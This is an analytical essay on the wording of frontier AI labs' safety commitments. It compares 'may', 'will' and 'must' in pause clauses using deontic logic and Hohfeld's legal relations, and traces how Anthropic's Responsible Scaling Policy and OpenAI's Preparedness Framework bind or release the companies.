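# Permissive and obligatory language in frontier AI safety commitments

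## What is the difference between saying a lab may pause and saying it must?

Frontier AI safety commitments are public statements by the companies that build the most capable AI models about how they will deal with severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The main forms are safety frameworks, charters and joint pledges. They contain both obligatory language, which states a duty using "must", "shall" or an unconditional "will", and permissive language, such as "may", "might" or "would consider", which leaves the choice with the company.

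A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the research group METR, covers twelve companies' frameworks. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frameworks as typically a series of "if-then commitments", which state what the company will do if a model has a given capability.

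Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A company first names a "tripwire" ability, such as coaching a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It then names the safeguards that a model with this ability needs. Determined users must reliably fail to get the coaching, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Nobody can test the ability directly, because that would involve building weapons, so testers set easier tasks and the company can act early to leave a margin. The company does not release the model, or even store it, until the safeguards are ready. In practice that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

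A charter is a shorter and more general document, such as the statement of principles OpenAI published in 2018 as the OpenAI Charter. In company law, however, a charter is the document a company files with a state to become a corporation, and the company can change it only by the steps that corporate law lays down. A sentence about safety has a different legal status in each kind of charter.

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. In the full text (AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)), the signers call the commitments voluntary and say their approaches "may evolve".

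Stopping or delaying a model is the most expensive commitment in any of these documents. A company can budget for tests, reports and security staff, but a pause has no fixed end, because it lasts until the safeguards work. It also postpones income from a model on which the company has already spent heavily, and it gives rivals time to catch up. As a rough measure of the money at stake, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024, and the pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project at $500 billion over four years. The other promises depend on the commitment to pause, because a company that promises safeguards without promising to wait for them has promised only to use whatever safeguards are ready. METR's counts are consistent with a pause being the most expensive commitment. All twelve frameworks contain safeguards on release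 and eleven contain protections against theft, but only nine set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development.

### Permission, duty and who holds the claim

Careful readers describe even these halting clauses differently. METR calls them "commitments" to halt, while the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists pauses among the "options" companies have for responding to a risk assessment. A company with a dangerous model ready for sale would have to halt under a commitment, but could choose not to if halting were only an option.

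Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, makes the difference exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from a single notion, OB p, "it is obligatory that p", and defines the others from it:

- p is permissible when not-p is not obligatory: PE p = ¬OB¬p.
- p is optional when neither p nor not-p is obligatory: OP p = ¬OB p ∧ ¬OB¬p.

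Before a company publishes a safety commitment, it has no duty to keep training its model, so it is already permitted to pause. In deontic logic, this permission is written ¬OB¬p, where p is "the company pauses" and OB means "it is obligatory that". "We may pause" only restates this permission, so a reader who already knew that the company was free to run its own business learns nothing new about its duties.

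"May" can grant permission or express likelihood, but neither use gives the public a commitment to hold a company to. Permission matters when the company already has a duty. If it has sold a customer a model for delivery in March, a contract term saying it "may pause" removes part of its duty to deliver. When "may" expresses likelihood, as in "it may rain", a reader learns that someone at the company has at least thought about pausing.

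The freedom that matters here is the freedom to carry on. In standard deontic logic, where duties cannot conflict, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so a company that must pause also may pause. What it lacks is permission not to. A pause clause is worth something to an outsider to the extent that it takes that permission away. (It does not follow that the company will in fact pause. People violate obligations, and the logic allows for this.)

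Saying that a lab must pause does not by itself take away its permission to pause. The reason goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. In the strict sense a right is a claim, and every claim one party has is matched by a duty on another. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off. A privilege is the absence of a duty. X has the privilege of walking on the land because X has no duty to stay off it.

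In Hohfeld's example, X owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X then loses, with respect to Y, the privilege of eating the salad, but keeps that privilege with respect to A, who is not a party to the contract. If X eats the salad, Y can complain of a broken duty but A cannot, even if A has read the contract.

A company that contracts with a government to pause under stated conditions owes that government a duty. A company that posts "we must pause" on its website has not obviously given anyone a claim, and if nobody has one, the company keeps the legal privilege of carrying on. Carrying on may still be morally wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, a promise gives the person who receives it a claim, and the public arguably received this one. But a moral claim alone does not give anyone grounds to sue. Hohfeld warned against confusing legal relations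 with the physical and mental facts that bring them about. Writing "must" is one such fact, and whether it creates a legal duty depends on what else the law requires, which for a contract includes an offer and an acceptance.

### Must, should, may and the trouble with "will"

Two machines cannot exchange data if their makers disagree about which parts of a standard are compulsory. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, therefore defined the verbs that mark how binding each requirement is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), better known as RFC 2119, defines MUST as "an absolute requirement". SHOULD means that a reader may have valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but must first understand and carefully weigh the full implications. MAY means that the item is "truly optional".

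The middle grade, SHOULD, is the most interesting for safety policy. Someone who departs from a SHOULD has not broken the standard, but unlike someone who declines a MAY, they need a reason, and a critic can ask to hear it.

The scale applies to company documents only by analogy. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarifies that the key words have their special meanings only in capitals and keep their normal English senses in lower case. Other bodies use different words for these distinctions. The style manual of IEEE SA (2021), the standards arm of a large engineers' association, uses "shall" for requirements and rules out "must".

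"Will" is not among Bradner's key words, and IEEE SA bars it from requirements and keeps it for statements of fact. This caution makes sense because "will" can express a promise ("I will pay you back on Friday"), a plan that a firm can drop without wronging anyone ("We will open a Berlin office next year"), or a prediction that can only turn out true or false ("Sales will fall in August"). "We will pause" could be any of these, and a company under pressure can choose the meaning afterwards. Karnofsky's formula for an if-then commitment in the Carnegie Endowment primer changes verbs halfway, from safeguards that "must be in place" to "we will delay" if needed.

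An unconditional "will" most naturally reads as a promise in a document that a company offers to governments and the public as a commitment. This is a reason to class it as obligatory language. Other readings are possible, though, and a drafter who wanted to rule them out could have written "must" or "shall".

### Five questions to put to a pause clause

The verb, then, is one part of what makes a clause bind. Five questions cover the whole:

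1. What triggers the clause, and who decides that the trigger has occurred?
2. How strong is the verb?
3. What act does the clause require?
4. Who may amend it?
5. Who may enforce it?

The trigger for a pause can be too vague, or the company may be the one that decides whether it has been met. Karnofsky summarised Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2024, as a commitment to pause "as needed", which leaves someone to decide when a pause is needed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found commitments in twelve frameworks so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Under the Seoul pledge, signers continue with a risky model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, so the signers themselves make that judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer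 2026* (2026) addresses both problems when it describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

Pausing can mean stopping a model's training, finishing training but holding back the release, or releasing the model to fewer people. These options burden a company to very different degrees. A clause can also offer a less burdensome alternative to pausing. In the 2024 version of its framework, which Karnofsky quotes, Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were late it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". A company could therefore comply by adding protocols, without pausing anything.

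Hohfeld uses "power" to mean the ability to change legal relations, one's own or someone else's. The recipient of an ordinary promise has the power to waive it, but the person who made it does not. A company that can rewrite its own framework has the power to release itself from its commitments. Companies do rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and the five most recent date from February 2026 or later. Many of those changes may be improvements, but a duty gives limited assurance if the company bound by it can remove it.

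In practice, the question of who holds Hohfeld's claim is the question of who can enforce the duty. A duty is enforceable when someone other than the company can get a court or regulator to apply it. To go to court, that person needs standing, the legal right to bring the particular claim.

### One lab, three sentences

Brackwater, an invented company, is training a large model and wants a sentence about pausing in its framework. Its lawyers circulate three drafts. In the last, X stands for a stated result, such as the model giving novices substantial help towards a biological weapon.

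| | "We may pause" | "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable" | "We must pause if an outside tester reports X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, and who decides | No trigger; Brackwater decides | Brackwater's own judgement | The tester's report |
| Verb | Permissive | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Act | A pause, if Brackwater wants one | A pause of unstated length | A pause of unstated length |
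| Who may amend | Brackwater | Brackwater | Brackwater |
| Who may enforce | Nobody, as there is no duty | Nobody, on the published sentence alone | Nobody, on the published sentence alone |

"We may pause" needs little comment. Whatever Brackwater does next, it will have acted consistently with the sentence.

No test result, however bad, can put a company in breach of the commitment "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable", although its condition, consequence and firm verb make it look much more like a promise. Suppose tests show that Brackwater's model helped three in ten novices past the hardest step in making a pathogen. A rival is about to release a similar model, and Brackwater's executives decide that the risk is acceptable with good filters. Brackwater can then continue training without breaking its word. The executives could have made the same decision, and still kept the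 commitment, if the figure had been six in ten.

The sentence requires Brackwater to pause if it judges the risk unacceptable, but nothing in it requires Brackwater to reach that judgement, whatever the evidence. Brackwater can therefore avoid the duty to pause, without breaking any duty, by not reaching the judgement. Although the sentence is worded as an obligation, it leaves pausing to Brackwater's discretion. Contract law has a related problem, called the illusory promise.

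Brackwater can still break this commitment in one way, by concluding that the risk is unacceptable and carrying on regardless. If its safety team wrote down that conclusion and the chief executive adopted it, a leaked memo could prove the breach, whereas nobody could prove a breach of "we may pause". But the company can avoid the constraint by being careful about what it concludes in writing, which is a poor incentive to build into a safety policy.

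If Brackwater's commitment says "we must pause if an outside tester reports X", its executives' opinion of the risk no longer matters, and anyone who sees the tester's report can check whether Brackwater paused. This gain comes far more from the trigger than from the verb. Most of it would remain if the commitment said "will" instead of "must", but nearly all of it would be lost if the trigger went back to the company's own judgment ("if we judge"), even with "must" kept in place.

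Brackwater can still evade this commitment. It can choose a lenient tester, or give a strict one too little access to find anything. It can pause for only an afternoon, or delete the sentence the week before the report is due. If it ignores the report, the public can protest, but nobody has an obvious legal claim based on the published sentence. If Brackwater put the same words into a binding contract with the tester, the tester would have a claim if Brackwater broke it, and Brackwater could not ordinarily drop the term without the tester's consent. Brackwater's customers and neighbours could read the contract but, like A in the salad case, would generally be unable to sue on it.

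## How has Anthropic's promise to pause changed since 2023?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the policy in force in December 2026, it promises to delay only when it has good evidence of certain facts about its rivals, and otherwise it can choose whether to delay. METR's list of nine versions is still complete. Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, and the newest version there is 3.4, in force since July 8.

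Five of the policy's nine versions are enough to show how the promise changed. Anthropic (2023) is version 1.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.2. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through five versions, of which 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 matter most to the promise to pause. In the table, ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The RSO is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy, and the LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

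| Version | Verb | Trigger, and who decides | Act | Who may amend | Who may enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Obligatory: "we commit to pause the scaling" | A model does too well on danger tests before the safeguards are ready; Anthropic runs the tests | Stop training, delay release, or both | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Nobody, on the text alone |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Obligatory: "we will pause training" | A model in training needs the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is not yet in place; the CEO and RSO decide | Stop training until the standard is in place | The board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO, consulting the LTBT | Nobody, on the text alone |
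| 3.0, February 2026 | Obligatory in two scenarios: "We will delay" | A highly capable model, plus strong or clear evidence about rivals; Anthropic decides | Delay development and deployment "as needed" | As in 2.2 | Nobody, on the text alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0; elsewhere permissive: "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0; no trigger for other pauses | As in 3.0; elsewhere, think about a pause | As in 2.2 | Nobody, on the text alone |
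| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1, but fewer models count as highly capable | As in 3.1 | As in 2.2 | Nobody, on the text alone |

The last two columns hardly change. In every version, the board can rewrite the policy after consulting the LTBT, but does not need its consent. The promise of notice has weakened slightly. In versions 1.0 and 2.2, Anthropic undertook to publish a change before it took effect, but since 3.0 it may publish the change on the day it takes effect.

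### A pause tied to test results

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were too weak or unreliable to matter. A model at ASL-3 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each level required containment measures before Anthropic trained or stored such a model, and deployment measures before anyone used one.

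Under the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), Anthropic had to pause if it could build an ASL-3 model but could not yet protect one. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in that case.

The procedure was quite specific. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware, and also every three months. It meant the tests to go off early, with a target margin of sixfold, so that training could continue safely while the testers worked. For self-copying, the alarm was a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. If a test went off and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and work out how much danger the model posed. What came next depended on the answer:

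- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to write new ones and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before it resumed.
- If the model was close to the next level, training stayed off until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

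Anthropic ran the tests and also judged whether they had been too cautious, so it always controlled whether the pause was triggered. But to dismiss a bad result, the company would have had to change a public document first, and critics could have compared the old text with the new. Brackwater's wording, "if we judge the risk unacceptable," would let it dismiss a bad result without changing any public document.

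Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could almost never cite competitors as a reason not to pause. It assessed the danger of its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote in a footnote that the catastrophic risk posed by others' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic "could envisage" loosening its restrictions in that case, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

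Anthropic originally also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible, since pausing was the most expensive commitment in the document. In version 2.2, Anthropic instead promised to warn "internal stakeholders" that it might pause and to run exercises to prepare. Version 3.0 has no promise to prepare for a pause.

### "We will pause training", and its limits

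Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it changed how the company would determine whether a model was dangerous. It dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold margin, and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be far too cautious. Instead, the company would have to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of each capability threshold. Under version 2.2, if it could not make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

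After this change, doubt counted against Anthropic, as it should under a cautious rule. But whether a case is "compelling" is much more open to dispute than whether a score is above 50%, and Anthropic's own executives made that judgment.

The pause clause in version 2.2 is arguably the firmest Anthropic has written. It applies during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Anthropic would compare the new model with one that already required the ASL-3 Security Standard. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that the standard was sufficient. Unlike Brackwater's drafts, the clause specifies how long the pause would last.

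The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of model weights by attackers such as criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Only failure to meet this standard could prolong the pause. Anthropic noted that it would resume training once the standard was in place, even if its protections against misuse by customers were not ready.

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but were faster or simpler, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. As written, the duty to pause pretraining ended only when the standard itself was in place. But the interim measures appeared in the same section, and Anthropic offered them for "any scenario" in which it needed ASL-3 safeguards and could not provide them at once. An executive could therefore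 argue that interim measures were enough to end the pause.

The CEO or the RSO would settle that argument too, because under footnote 16 Anthropic would follow the judgement of either officer wherever the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous". It would then try to clarify the text in the next update. The two officers also made the "ultimate determination" on whether a model was near a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board and the LTBT before going ahead, but did not need their approval.

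Anthropic also wrote the standard it would have to meet to end a pause, and it could change that standard. The only change it recorded for version 2.2 did so. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to protect against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. That may well be right, but the change left Anthropic with less to do before it met the condition for resuming.

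About six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had released itself from its 2023 duty to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and likewise for each higher level. It dropped this commitment because it "would add unnecessary complexity", and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic could make this change without the agreement of anyone outside the company, which makes it a clear example of Hohfeld's "power".

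The limit in footnote 17 lasted the longest. It covers a case in which another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the danger would be small. If it does, it "will" acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

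"Might" is permissive, and it matters here because it lets Anthropic weaken a duty it already had. If Anthropic lowers the required safeguards, it meets them sooner and the pause ends. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable. By May 2025, it had reserved the right to treat those models as a reason to proceed with weaker safeguards.

### Delay that depends on rivals

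Version 3.0 moved that idea from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic (2026) called the new text "the voluntary framework we use", whereas in 2023 it had offered "a public commitment" and called some of its terms "difficult, binding constraints". The policy opens by justifying the change on the grounds that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

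Anthropic responded by separating what it would do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table sets out both for each capability threshold. For AI systems that could automate AI research, for instance, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Under the much more demanding industry recommendation, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

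Anthropic would once have needed safeguards of that strength to end a pause. For its highest research threshold, version 2.2 required at least a security standard that protected against theft by states. The equivalent in version 3.0 is a recommendation about what an unnamed developer "should" do, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations "unilaterally". In its own column, Anthropic still makes one firm promise, to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

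Many of Anthropic's plans for new safeguards went into a separate document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic requires itself to have a Roadmap and to report on it. The goals inside are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it "will strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The wording of the goals shows how slippery "will" can be. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, includes one that begins "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method". On its own this reads as a promise. A few lines later Anthropic gives itself "moderate confidence" of succeeding, as one would for a forecast. (It finished the job in October 2026, ahead of time.)

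The remaining part of the pause clause is in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which describes three scenarios. All but one of the appendix's clauses depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning very roughly that it could double the pace of AI progress.

The scenario headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. This duty lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is a lower standard than the clear evidence needed to trigger it. Anthropic defines neither "soon" nor "significant".

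The next scenario is "Competitors have strong safety measures". It applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or beat their overall safety, "as far as we can tell", and will delay until it does. If even one of these competitors cannot make such arguments, this scenario does not require Anthropic to delay.

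Under "general upleveling", Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could also adopt with similar or less effort. Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" anything in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, and a competitor, Brackwater, will finish one a month later with poor safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither duty to delay applies. If Brackwater hired a good safety team and could make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic would have to match it. If Brackwater fell two years behind, Anthropic would have to make its own case for safety before continuing. The appendix therefore requires no delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people concerned about races. Anthropic would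 presumably reply that this is deliberate, because pausing then would give Brackwater the lead.

That reply does not cover cases in which Anthropic doesn't know whether a scenario applies. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell and "will have to use our best judgment". Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as dangerous. Under 3.0, if it cannot show that its rivals are far behind or well protected, it has no duty to delay, so uncertainty now favours continuing.

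By late 2026, the condition about Anthropic's own models was no longer hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told prospective shareholders it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models were already past an early warning threshold. Whether Anthropic must delay now depends largely on what it believes about other companies.

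### "Would strongly consider"

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic would pause only in the scenarios listed in Appendix A. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, the company added that its commitments "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action" in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover.

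Anthropic describes this as a clarification in its update log. It says it "remain[s] free to" pause whenever it sees fit, as it already was under version 3.0. This is correct, because a list of cases in which Anthropic must stop does not take away its general permission to stop. The addition is still useful because it heads off the inference that Anthropic has decided to carry on in cases missing from the list.

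The phrase "would strongly consider" creates no duty to pause. At most, it creates a duty to consider pausing, which Anthropic could meet and still decide to continue. It is weaker than Bradner's SHOULD because Anthropic owes nobody a reason for deciding against a pause. Anthropic also words this differently across its documents: it "would strongly consider" a pause in the policy, "may consider" one in the policy's changelog, and is "free to" pause in the update log. All three phrases describe the same liberty, so quoting only the first would give readers too strong an impression of the promise.

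Version 3.1's new definition of "highly capable" changed the pause clause more than these sentences did. Version 3.0 had called a model highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under 3.1, the definition was met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress was running at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain, because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency produce a ninefold gain in a year, and doubling that rate produces an 81-fold gain.

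Version 3.4 made the second test harder to meet by also requiring progress to be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. For example, if that record were ninefold a year, and AI tools were keeping progress at ninefold when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold, AI would have doubled the rate, because nine is three squared. This would meet the numerical part of the 3.1 test but not the 3.4 test, which would require 81-fold progress a year.

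Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for this. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may hold steady rather than speed up, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But both duties to delay apply only if there is a highly capable model, so Anthropic can make them apply less often by editing that definition, without changing the pause clause.

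### What Anthropic must still do

The firmest duties in version 3.4 concern reporting. Anthropic "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether, and why, Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Because the deadline depends only on the time since the last report, anyone can tell whether the company is late. If Anthropic finds that it is using an unreleased model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

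The content of the reports binds Anthropic less. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes". It can therefore comply by weakening a safeguard and reporting the change, although it adds that it "should" try hard not to let lasting changes raise the risk significantly.

External review is required when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the models qualify. It has less control over the second condition, which is met if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the cuts are that extensive. The reviewers see an almost complete text and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They must protect confidential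 information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct.

Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the LTBT has been able to demand an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the usual conditions hold. Anthropic must now get the LTBT's approval for the choice of reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the LTBT, and must brief it regularly. These powers address one of the worries about Brackwater's third draft, that a company can pick a lenient tester, but they do not let the LTBT order a pause.

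Since version 3.0, the LTBT has had one power that comes closer to a veto. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, and justify going ahead partly on the ground that its models add little to that risk. It must then publish how it compares with its competitors, the benefits of its continued work, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This adds a procedure to what footnote 17 already allowed, and the trust could cause the company serious trouble by refusing approval. But Anthropic decides whether the argument played a "major role", and because a Risk Report covers models already in use, approval may come after the release.

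Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the RSO or to an executive who does not answer to the RSO. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, update the board every quarter and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. Staff must be able to take complaints about the RSO to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Version 3.4 narrowed access to the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200, so fewer people can now notice if something is missing.

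Version 3.0 drops some of Anthropic's earlier duties, including its promise in version 2.2 to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. Anthropic must still commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it does not assess whether Anthropic should have stopped.

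In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counts the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency, but cautions that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI's biggest worry is that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything to make up for it. On balance, GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice, but it leaves open whether the change will be a net benefit.

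The argument from honesty is good if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. Footnote 17 is some evidence that it would instead have lowered the safeguards, leaving no promise to break. The loss is therefore real but smaller than a comparison of version 1.0 with version 3.4 suggests. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it decided to lower its safeguards, admitted how high the risk was and raised the matter with the government, whereas under version 3.4 it can continue unless its own evidence about its competitors requires it to stop.

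## What do the other companies' safety frameworks oblige them to do?

OpenAI has kept firm rules of the kind that Anthropic gave up. Unless it invokes a separate competitor clause, it must withhold some models and stop developing others, whatever its rivals are doing. But it decides for itself whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated April 15, 2025) deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help to make a known biological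 weapon. A "Critical" model creates a danger with no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as bad as the worst known ones.

### Withholding a "High" model

A model rated High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before OpenAI deploys it. This language is obligatory, and it clearly requires OpenAI to withhold the model until the safeguards are good enough. The rule can also apply to agents that only OpenAI staff use, if they are a big enough advance on earlier systems.

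The word "sufficiently" makes the phrase imprecise, because OpenAI gives no figure for the risk that may remain. An appendix lists possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and banning users who make them, but OpenAI warns against treating the list as definitive. OpenAI's announcement of the new text, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one. But it criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

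Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, its staff have to write a Safeguards Report. The report should list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works and estimate the remaining risk. Brackwater, which promises to pause "if we judge the risk unacceptable", could avoid assessing the risk at all, whereas OpenAI has to put its assessment in writing. OpenAI can still reach a lenient conclusion, and outsiders may see only a redacted summary.

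OpenAI also has some discretion over when the duty begins. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. A model that passes one does not automatically count as High, because the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A bad test should not settle the question, but this discretion also means that an outsider cannot use a score to show that the duty has begun.

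The trigger is stricter than it looks because OpenAI measures a model's help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't change if rivals later release dangerous models, so OpenAI cannot say that its own model falls below High because a terrorist could already get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced a release rule that depended on a test result with one that depends on a judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because good safeguards could already bring a dangerous model down to a permissible score. Under the old method, which OpenAI now calls flawed, the company retested a model with its safeguards on. Under the new method, the model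 stays High and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately.

### Halting a "Critical" one

OpenAI's duty starts earlier for Critical models, which must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In each of the three categories, a table of thresholds also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

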